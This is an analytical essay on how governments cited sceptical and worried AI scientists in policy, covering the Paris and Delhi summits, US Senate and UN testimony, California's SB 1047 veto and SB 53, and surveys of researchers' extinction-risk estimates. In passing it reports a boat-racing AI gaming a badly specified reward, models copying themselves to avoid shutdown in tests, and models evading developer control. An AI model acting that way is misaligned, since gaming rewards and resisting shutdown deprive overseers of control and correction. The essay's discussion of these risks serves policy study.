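India's summit in February 2026, a year after Paris, continued the move from safety towards innovation and national champions, according to *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026). India had a different government and different advisers, so interests shared by the two hosts are a more likely cause of the move than the opinions of a few scientists in Paris.

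### Cause, justification or cover

Scientists change a decision if officials would have decided differently without them. Officials can also cite scientists to help justify a decision they have already made. And scientists can make a decision easier to defend even if no official names them. A minister who ignores a warning from Hinton looks ignorant or reckless if every eminent scientist agrees with Hinton, but much less so if another winner of the same prize calls the warning ridiculous.

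There is almost no evidence that LeCun or Li changed what Paris decided. The dates nearly rule out Li's influence on the declaration's safety paragraph, unless she advised the drafters privately in January or earlier. LeCun is more likely to have had an effect because he had access to French officials from 2023. But France had strong reasons of its own for its position, and no published document shows an official changing course after hearing him.

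Bouverot, who co-chaired the AI Commission and prepared the summit, is a much clearer link between them. The Commission had proposed an international fund for public interest AI, and the summit launched a platform for the same purpose. So the Commission probably influenced the summit through her, but on a subject that has little to do with extinction.

The hosts seldom used the sceptics as a justification either. Bouverot and Macron did not cite LeCun or Li against Bengio. The exception may be the banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais, which read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. This wording is far closer to Li's slogan than Bouverot's remarks about science fiction were, and it is the best sign that the hosts and a sceptic shared a message.

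It is unclear whether Li or the organisers used the phrase first. The banners hung in the hall three days after her article appeared, but organisers normally order banners more than three days ahead. They may have seen her article or speech in advance and borrowed the phrase. Li may equally have taken it from them, or both may have used a phrase that was already in use.

The evidence fits the third role best. Li's keynote and LeCun's plenary talk let the hosts present the summit as taking science seriously, even though little of it was about loss of control. This would have been harder if the only famous scientists in Paris had been Bengio and others who shared his fears.

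It is uncertain how much the sceptical scientists' support helped the hosts. Bengio, Tegmark and Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticised the summit anyway, and newspapers around the world quoted them. The hosts also had respectable defenders who were not AI scientists. In *Expert Comment*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, three Oxford scholars of ethics and law, welcomed the shift away from rhetoric about existential threats. LeCun and Li probably saved the hosts some embarrassment, but if neither had attended, Macron would still have wanted data centres and Vance would still have attacked regulation.

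### Papers that could settle it

The most useful document would be the draft that EU member states discussed on 14 January, six days before Trump took office. If that draft already lacked the promise to monitor companies' commitments, his government is unlikely to have caused the cut, although his advisers could have made their wishes known earlier. If the promise was still there and was removed by 30 January, American pressure becomes a much more likely explanation. Member states also sent written comments, which might show whether one of them asked for the cut.

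Other documents could show more directly what part the scientists played. Li's invitation and the organisers' list of candidates for the keynote might show whether they chose her for her views on risk. The order for the banners would show when they were ordered. Notes of LeCun's meetings with ministers and Macron's staff in autumn 2023 would be even more useful, particularly any that mention the AI Act. American and French diplomatic notes from January 2025 could confirm or refute the Times story about existential risk. Researchers may be able to obtain the European drafts under EU access-to-documents rules, but French diplomatic papers usually stay closed for at least 25 years.

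## Which other governments and international bodies turned to these scientists?

LeCun and Li had both spoken to governments elsewhere before they went to Paris. American senators questioned LeCun in September 2023, and the UN Security Council heard from both in December 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom of California tied a sceptic's name to a decision more closely than any French official did when he vetoed an AI safety bill that Li had opposed and named her as an adviser on the same day.

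### LeCun before the Senate Intelligence Committee

LeCun testified in Washington on 19 September 2023, the day France set up its AI Commission with him as a member. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the American spy agencies, had called three witnesses on AI and national security. The other two were Benjamin Jensen, a specialist in military planning at the think tank CSIS, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology.

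None of the three discussed extinction as such. In his written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), LeCun told the senators that even the most powerful AI was "quite far from approximating human intelligence", though he admitted that the success of language models had surprised him. He mostly argued for open-source AI, but he also supported common standards for transparency and red teaming.

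LeCun came closest to the subject when Senator Jon Ossoff asked what he was recommending. According to the transcript in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), LeCun replied that some people thought AI, "particularly in the future, will be too dangerous to be accessible". He said that he and Meta believed the opposite, that opening up the basic technology was the way to make it safe. He also made an argument about competition rather than safety, that openness was the only known way to move as fast as possible and stay ahead of competitors.

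Ding gave an example of a machine doing what nobody intended. An AI system that was supposed to race a boat around a course learned to collect points by crashing it, because its programmers had specified the reward badly. The committee's chairman, Mark Warner, thought this was one step away from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and asked whether the public should "trust the vendors alone" to decide what was safe.

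LeCun answered that products already have regulators, that good people with AI far outnumber bad ones, and that the objective-driven systems he was working on would be easier to control. Warner still thought LeCun was leaving the decision to companies. Ding then pointed out that everybody in the boat example had been trying to do the right thing. This is a good reply to LeCun because well-meaning people can cause accidents, and having more of them does not prevent that.

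In his opening remarks, Warner drew on LeCun's scepticism about a different subject, the limits of current AI. He wanted to hear where AI systems fell short of "the loftiest claims about their capabilities", a question the two had already discussed. He accepted LeCun as an authority on what AI could not yet do, but doubted that Meta should judge the safety of its own models.

Bengio and Stuart Russell, who are on the other side of the debate, had already testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described his research field as the problem of keeping power, "forever", over entities more powerful than people. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, used LeCun's standing as well as his own when he wrote that recent advances had led many top researchers, "including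 us three" (Bengio, Hinton and LeCun), to revise their estimates of when AI would reach human level.

Two months later LeCun told the intelligence committee that human-level AI might be a decade or two away, so Bengio was right to cite him on timing. But LeCun did not share Bengio's fear of what would happen then, so the citation supports only part of Bengio's case and shows that scientists who warn about AI can cite a colleague as selectively as governments do.

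In December 2023, Andrew Ng took part in a Senate forum whose hosts included Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the senators who had questioned LeCun's panel. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), Ng complained of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe". The Senate was collecting opinions from eminent figures on both sides in these months.

### The Security Council, December 2024

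The United States held the presidency of the UN Security Council in December 2024 and made AI one of its "signature events", according to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preview by an independent group that follows the Council. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting on 19 December. LeCun and Li were the only briefers besides the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Li opened her speech by thanking Blinken for the invitation (Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of International Peace and Security*). She also sat on Guterres's Scientific Advisory Board, so the Americans had an obvious reason to choose her regardless of her views on extinction.

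LeCun told the UN Security Council, "There is no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the record of its *9821st meeting* (2024). He added that current AI was not a significantly greater threat than search engines and textbooks. He expected superintelligent systems, probably within a decade or two, and said they would "do our bidding and remain under our control". He said guardrails would shape their behaviour much as inviolable laws would shape a person's.

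The first claim was defensible, and the International AI Safety Report said much the same a month later. The comparison with textbooks was already doubtful, given the report's evidence on biological weapons. The forecast about superintelligence was the boldest of the three, and LeCun did not tell the ministers and ambassadors that it depended on a design nobody had yet built.

He spent more time on open models. He said people had downloaded Meta's Llama models 650 million times. He asked governments to help train a free model for the whole world and to write rules that would not hinder open-source AI. Li did not mention extinction. She named bias, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems as known risks, asked for public investment with a "moonshot mentality", and proposed an international research institute that would also set norms for responsible AI.

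Blinken spoke next and did not repeat LeCun's reassurance. He said AI could pose "tremendous threats" if people misused it, and that a malfunctioning algorithm in a weapons system could start a conflict by accident. He praised the international network of AI safety institutes that his government had launched the month before. He said that even after hearing such "brilliant minds", he did not think anyone could fully predict the future of AI.

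None of the other fourteen members cited LeCun on existential risk either, although most thanked him. Some said nearly the opposite. South Korea's representative warned that future dangers could come from "AI being out of human control" and quoted Henry Kissinger's last book in support. Slovenia's representative said Guterres had called AI both the greatest opportunity and "an existential threat". The representative of France, LeCun's home country, talked about disinformation, cyberattacks and the coming summit in Paris.

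The British representative mentioned with pride that two British AI scientists had just won Nobel Prizes. He gave no names, but one must have been Hinton. The representative did not mention that Hinton had spent the previous year and a half warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

Bouverot said "no evidence" less than two months later. She could have taken the words from LeCun, but they are an obvious phrase for anyone who doubts a risk.

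### The veto in California

Senate Bill 1047, by the Californian state senator Scott Wiener, addressed catastrophic risk from AI. It would have made AI companies test their models and disclose their safety protocols, to stop people from using the models to wipe out the state's electric grid or help build chemical weapons, for example (ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*). It would also have protected whistleblowers. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill. Li and LeCun criticised it, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

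Li argued against the bill in an article for Fortune in August 2024. According to Fortune's (2024) summary after the veto, she thought it was well-intended but would harm American innovation. Among other things, she feared that it would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and that it would hurt open-source work and university research. These are objections to a particular law, and someone who fears extinction could share them.

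The bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster with cheap access for researchers and start-ups, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Li had been asking for public computing power for years, so this part should have pleased her, and she must have thought the rest of the bill bad enough to outweigh it.

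Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said that companies must adopt safety protocols. But he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what AI can do and where it is heading.

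*Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), released by the governor's office and dated the day of the veto, mentions "the 'godmother of AI,' Dr. Fei-Fei Li" before anyone else except the governor. She was to help lead the state's work on guardrails with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Fortune described the group as a task force led by Li. Newsom also ordered state agencies to widen their assessment of potential catastrophes.

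Li could have caused the veto, since her article appeared weeks earlier and Newsom then turned to her. But much of the technology industry, on which California depends heavily, also opposed the bill. Google thanked the governor the same day and said it looked forward to working with his initiative, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). A governor who had decided on a veto for economic reasons would still have wanted Li beside him, because her presence made the veto look like a request for better science. Correspondence between Li and his office from August and September 2024 would be the best evidence of whether she influenced the decision itself.

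### What Li's group said about risks nobody has seen yet

The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June 2025. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were the co-leads, and Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer did most of the writing. Bengio was among the reviewers of the draft. The report took no position on any bill. It said that policy should rest on observed harms and also on "prediction and analysis grounded in technical methods and historical experience", meaning comparisons with other technologies, modelling, simulations, and tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave.

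They accepted such evidence because the science of testing AI is much less mature than that of medicine, where officials can often wait for randomised trials. A government that insisted on that standard for AI would have almost no evidence to use. The group also thought early decisions were hard to reverse, citing the history of the internet. They warned that without safeguards powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", but noted that experts disagree about how likely these are.

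Most of their recommendations would produce more evidence:

- Developers should publish more about their safety practices and about how they test models before release.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, and also outside researchers who test a company's models.
- Developers and others should report harmful incidents to the state, as drug companies report side effects.
- Lawmakers should choose the thresholds for these duties, such as computing power or number of users, to suit the purpose of each rule, and revise them as AI changes.

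Four months earlier, Li had asked governments for "science, not science fiction", which people can take to mean that policy should deal only with AI that already exists. The group she co-led in California said that policy should not be limited in this way. Its text had more than twenty contributors, so nobody can attribute a particular sentence to her, and the same caution applies to LeCun's place on the French AI Commission. But as one of three co-leads, Li bears more responsibility for her group's text than LeCun, one of fifteen members, does for the commission's. That makes her group's text the best available guide to what her slogan means as policy.

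When Newsom presented the group's findings, he also used its standing to oppose President Trump, who was then pushing a spending bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Office of Governor Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) contrasts Trump with "the nation's top experts" and again calls Li "the godmother of AI". Her name had accompanied the veto of a state AI bill in September 2024. Nine months later Newsom had a different opponent, so he could use her name to defend the right of states to pass such laws without any change in her views.

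### What SB 53 kept

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener. The Office of Governor Newsom (2025) said the law "builds on recommendations" from the experts' report. The table compares the two bills with what the experts advised.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Li's group, June 2025 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers test models and disclose their protocols | More disclosure of safety practices and testing | Large developers publish their safety frameworks |
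| Whistleblowers | Legal protection | Legal protection | Legal protection |
| Incidents | Developers report them to the state | A reporting system for harmful events | Developers report critical incidents to the state |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audits | Legal protection for outside testers | No compulsory audits |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Not among the group's eight principles | No such duty |
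| Public computing | CalCompute | Not among the group's eight principles | A consortium to plan CalCompute |

Much of what SB 53 shares with the experts' advice was already in SB 1047, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence that the advice shaped the law. The timing is better evidence. Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with only the whistleblower and CalCompute provisions, then added the publishing and reporting duties in July, a few weeks after the experts had recommended them. Both he and the governor named the advice as the reason for the change, whereas there is no comparable evidence for Paris.

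SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk. The definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, including when a model evades the control of its developer or user. California therefore had loss of control in law by the end of September 2025, while France had left it off the agenda that February. The governor justified the law with the work of a group co-led by a sceptic.

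People who fear extinction can still point to losses from the veto of SB 1047. California went a year without a law, and developers avoided the bill's audits and shutdown requirement. Li is to blame only if Newsom would have signed the bill without her, which is doubtful given the opposition from industry.

### New Delhi: Bengio on the platform

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, included a session on the role of science in governing AI. Guterres opened it with the slogan "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* (2026). Li had also complained of two kinds of exaggeration. Guterres knew both her and Bengio from his advisory board, and the slogan would suit either of them, so it doesn't show that he was siding with Li.

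Bengio spoke next, introduced by the moderator as the most cited living scientist in the world. He conceded that AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, often disagree about what to expect and even about how to interpret the evidence. He argued that officials should pay attention to clues, without waiting for proof, if the outcome could be catastrophic. He compared the problem to tipping points in the climate, where scientists have too little past experience to be sure that a given one will occur. This comparison is more honest than Tegmark's asteroid because it includes the uncertainty. It still makes the case for AI risk look somewhat stronger than it is, because climate scientists can at least model an ice sheet with known physics.

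India's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, spoke for the host country and favoured what he called a "techno-legal" approach, in which engineers build the rules into a system's design, as India had done with its digital public services. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist in Madras and a member of the new UN scientific panel on AI, complained that the stories about AI's effects on society all came from the West, and wanted research on children and communities in India. Both men's priorities were closer to Li's than to Bengio's, but neither cited an eminent sceptic in reply to Bengio. Digital Watch describes the speakers as building on one another's points without open disagreement.

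Bouverot, who was also there, argued that good policy depends on accurate predictions, because governments may need a universal basic income if AI eliminates jobs, while workers need retraining if it only changes them. This is sensible, but relying on forecasts fits badly with her reason for leaving loss of control aside a year earlier. She also mentioned France's nominee to the UN panel, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, who had served with her on the AI Commission.

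Brad Smith of Microsoft warned forecasters of every kind. He had asked his company's AI assistant to grade the technology industry's past predictions, and it gave them an average mark of 25 percent. An AI system's marks are weak evidence, but LeCun and Bengio should both keep his warning in mind.

### Seoul: a sceptic without a government

LeCun spoke in Seoul on 12 October 2026, at a hotel round table on international cooperation in industrial AI. The photo credit in the article by 박 suggests that the organisers were Aitomatic, an AI company, and the committee of an industry conference. There is no sign that the Korean government invited him or that a Korean official repeated what he said.

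When LeCun arrived, the country's news was full of an American debate about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had voiced fears that AI might become uncontrollable. LeCun told reporters that AI taking over the world was science fiction, and that today's systems were not smart enough to control humanity. He said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building a jet aircraft.

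With that last remark, he concedes more than he may have intended. An aircraft cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design, and the regulator can ground the whole fleet after a crash. If AI had similar standards, officials would sometimes have to delay a model, which is roughly what people who want to slow development are requesting. His point about today's systems also does not address the concerns of people who fear later ones.

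### Trump needed no scientist

On 10 September 2026, a month before the extinction debate came up during LeCun's visit to Seoul, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he answered, according to *Trump dismisses AI extinction fears as lab staff urge a slowdown* (Constantin, 2026). He was worried about losing to China, which he said would leave the United States in "a very bad position". He put the American lead at about a year.

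He named no scientist, though he could have quoted LeCun, Li, Ng or Marcus, and he made no claim about what AI can do. His reason was rivalry, which was already a familiar argument in Washington. At LeCun's hearing in 2023, the committee's vice chairman, Marco Rubio, who later became Trump's Secretary of State, had asked whether the United States could risk limiting its AI if an enemy did not. LeCun had told the same senators that open models would keep America ahead, so the sceptics did supply arguments for the race, although politicians had already thought of it on their own.

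The people calling for limits that week relied more on expertise. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and staff at both companies backed calls for a slowdown. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". Members of Congress proposed new rules, and the European Commission called for global ones before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Coxon and his colleagues had won no famous prizes, and their authority came from working on the systems. Officials can learn a good deal from them about what those systems do in the laboratory, but much less about the odds of extinction, which nobody can measure.

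Newsom insisted that he took the danger seriously while rejecting a safety bill, and he needed someone like Li to reconcile the two positions. Trump told reporters that he had no such concern, so he had no conflict to resolve. That single remark is thin evidence about a whole administration, but it suggests that an eminent sceptic is useful to a government when it wants to reject safety rules while still saying that it takes the danger seriously.

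## How divided are AI researchers, and how should governments weigh the split?

Newsom, Blinken and the hosts in Paris each turned to a few famous scientists. Tens of thousands of other people do research on AI, and since 2023 several teams have surveyed large numbers of them about how worried they are. The answers vary widely, partly because researchers disagree and partly because the teams asked different questions.

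### A median of 5 percent

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to nearly everyone who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals, offering them $50 each. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their views on "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three wordings of the question, chosen at random.

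| What might cause the disaster | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Respondents' median estimate of the chance that losing control of AI would ruin humanity was twice their median estimate of the chance that AI advances would do so in any way, even though the second includes the first. This was probably because the wording of the narrower question gave people a definite picture of how things might go wrong. Even more oddly, their combined forecasts put the chance that machines would beat people at every task at 50% by 2047, but the chance that machines could do every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116.

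The wording also covers existential risks other than extinction, since humans who lived forever under the rule of machines would count as disempowered. Katja Grace, who led the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction.

The median estimate was 5 percent, so people who fear extinction can truthfully say that half of these researchers saw at least a 5 percent chance of permanent ruin, and sceptics can truthfully say that the typical researcher saw a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

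Other figures from the survey can support either side. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, cites the 38 percent of respondents who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. An opponent could cite the 68 percent who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but respondents were split on the pace of AI progress, with 38 percent saying they would feel most hopeful if it sped up and 35 percent if it slowed down.

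### Who answers, and who refuses

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of the questions reflected the "AI-doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many unworried researchers also declined, the published figures are too high.

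AI Impacts has a fairly good answer. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given the subject little or no thought also had a median estimate of 5 percent, and they are unlikely to have joined to raise an alarm. This is strong evidence that activists did not dominate the sample, but it also means that many answers were first impressions.

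People's first estimates of small probabilities change easily with how the question is asked. In another study, which Grace and colleagues discuss, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format. The lower estimates came from people who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers are more used to numbers, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Still, nobody should base a policy on the difference between 5 percent and 2 percent.

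The strongest sign of how self-selection can skew answers comes from a public event on existential risk at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of the first question in the table was 50.5 percent. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since the question was first asked, but people who choose to attend such an event are plainly a poor sample of any wider group.

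### Three percent who worry most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), appears to show the opposite result. The team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which includes everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited.

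They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by subject. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent, well behind malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Another 4 percent were about keeping AI aligned with human wishes or under control.

The UCL team called this a corrective to the emphasis on speculative risks. Karanam, a member of the team, wrote *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answered the question with "Our survey suggests not". But the survey cannot show that, because a researcher who thinks extinction 5 percent likely and mass fraud certain may well name fraud, just as a homeowner can worry mostly about the mortgage and still insure the house against fire. The 3 percent and 5 percent figures are compatible because the first is a share of people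 and the second is a probability that people gave.

The UCL results support Fei-Fei Li's claim that other risks are more pressing, if that means AI researchers consider them more pressing, but not LeCun's claim that the danger does not exist. Karanam, who read thousands of the answers, says the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because more people worried about controlling advanced AI.

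### Specialists and the meaning of "catastrophic"

The highest risk estimates come from people who study AI risk for a living. Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After each round, the experts saw one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own. They thought that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. Their average estimate for "dangerous capabilities", which include deception, weapons design and the ability to self-copy, was 21.5 percent.

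In this study, a catastrophe could be a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or an equally grave harm to something like democracy, so a newspaper could easily misreport that figure as a one-in-five chance of doom. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.1 percent of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasters in earlier tournaments, where a catastrophe meant some 800 million deaths, put the chance of one by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent.

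The panel was also partly self-selected, since some experts nominated themselves or were referred by colleagues. Each rated only the risks they knew well, which may be the ones that worry them most. Even so, they disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, though most expected substantial harm.

### Why do they disagree?

Severin Field, a researcher on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, looked for the beliefs behind experts' differing estimates of AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, about 10 percent. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always switch off, while others saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a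 drive to preserve itself.

The clusters fit Li and Bengio closely. They fit LeCun less well, because he expects machines to have their own goals but thinks engineers will choose those goals. Many respondents did not fit well either. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements.

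Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Only 21 percent of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the technical name for Bengio's argument about self-preservation. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

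This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People may also have read more about safety because they were already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship that paid for the study. And unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence cannot explain LeCun's view, since he has publicly debated the concept with Bengio.

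Learning more about the other side's arguments may not reduce the disagreement much. Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies predictions, ran an experiment in which sceptics and worried experts discussed AI risk for about eight weeks. The typical sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 0.1 percent, and the typical worried expert put it at over 20 percent. The discussions barely changed the two groups' estimates.

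### What does a Turing Award show?

A prize in machine learning is good evidence that its winner understands how neural networks learn. Predicting extinction also requires judging how companies will deploy AI, whether governments will react in time, what an AI system could do to an army or a food supply, and whether anyone would survive. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will surpass people by 2050, a 20 percent chance that such AI would escape control, and a 10 percent chance that an escape would kill everyone. The chance of all three happening is then 1 percent. A prizewinner's expertise bears mostly on the first figure, somewhat on the second and hardly at all on the third.

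*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly splits the probability into four parts, but offers only "rough numerical guesses" for them. It quotes LeCun's estimate of zero and Hinton's of about 50 percent from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. Such lists omit the definitions and dates. Hinton called 10 percent within a decade "not unreasonable" in September 2026, and Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20 percent was for AI that "turns out catastrophic", which may not mean extinction.

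Fame doesn't indicate forecasting skill either. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades and found that they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. The best-known experts did slightly worse than the lesser-known ones. Although these forecasts were about politics, they are relevant here because what happens to humanity under AI depends partly on politics.

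AI researchers as a group have also misjudged their own subject. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of those experts gave 81 percent and another quarter only 30 percent, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, was proved with AI in November 2026.

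Researchers' error of more than two decades on a question close to their own work is a reason to distrust their confidence in either direction, although one unexpected result cannot prove a probability estimate wrong. People without their credentials sometimes expect faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the typical superforecaster (an amateur or professional with an unusually accurate forecasting record) expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, and the typical expert by 2030.

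In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. The specialists may know something that the superforecasters miss, or people may specialise in AI risk because they already think the danger is large.

### Goldman's five tests

A minister cannot check the mathematics of a world model. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree: the arguments they offer, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

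**Arguments.** Goldman doubts that a layperson can judge technical premises, but thinks anyone can notice whether an expert answers objections. Bengio does a little better than LeCun on this test. He and Russell have explained why a machine might resist shutdown without any human-like ambition, and LeCun's reply depends on guardrails that nobody has yet built or tested. LeCun has also answered critics by calling them paranoid. But Bengio's side evades objections too, as with Tegmark's charge of "asteroid denial", and the test favours good debaters whether or not they are right.

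Goldman argues that the number of experts who share an opinion matters only if they reached it independently, since a guru with a thousand disciples is still one source. Many AI researchers trained with one another, and the 2023 signatories could see who else had signed, so their opinions may not be independent. With that caveat, most researchers surveyed agree with LeCun about the technology. In an AAAI survey of 475 people that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. LeCun is more isolated on risk, because 58 percent of respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Hinton is isolated too if his estimate really is 50 percent, since only one respondent in ten gave such outcomes at least a 25 percent chance.

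Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, so it is no reason to trust one of them over the others on extinction risk. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, but that was for work on neural networks and doesn't make his view on extinction more credible.

LeCun worked for Meta and now runs an AI company, while Hinton gave up a post at Google. Their interests are relevant to how governments weigh their views, but assessing those interests takes more care than listing employers.

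Goldman thought experts' track records could be the most useful evidence, because a layperson who could never have made a prediction can often see whether it came true. The table lists some of the clearest cases.

| Who and when | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outdo them within five years | Wrong. Hospitals still train and employ them. |
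| LeCun, January 2022 | However powerful, a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year. |
| LeCun, June 2023 | The current type of language model would disappear within five years | Open until mid-2028 |
| Bengio, June 2023 | Self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any AI system | Partly supported. Models facing shutdown tried to copy themselves in artificial tests from late 2024. |
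| LeCun, 2024 | Language models are not good for mathematics | Wrong by 2026 |

Hinton has since said that he meant only the reading of scans and was wrong about the timing. He overestimated how fast a working technology would change a profession, and he could be making the same mistake in his warnings about AI. LeCun has underestimated language models in each of his errors, which weakens his reassurance where it depends on their limits. He could still be right that engineers can control whatever replaces these models.

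None of the three has a record of predicting catastrophes, and officials cannot check the estimates they most want to check. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will fit both LeCun's expectation and Hinton's 10 percent estimate, which implies a 90 percent chance of survival. Goldman's tests therefore give a government some reason to discount LeCun on language models, a slight reason to prefer Bengio's arguments, and no reason to accept anyone's estimate of the risk.

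### One dissenter in the room

Scientists who disagree affect an audience differently in person than in a survey. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, tested this in a study published in 2016. He told participants how a panel of economists had voted on various questions. On some the panel was almost unanimous, and on others it was split. One group saw only the vote counts, while another also saw a comment from an economist on each side.

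The people who read the comments from both sides found it harder to tell near-unanimity from real division, even though they had the correct numbers in front of them. Journalists call giving a fringe view equal time "false balance." In a survey experiment on environmental policy with about 1,000 Americans, the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a modest amount of scientific dissent lowered public support for action.

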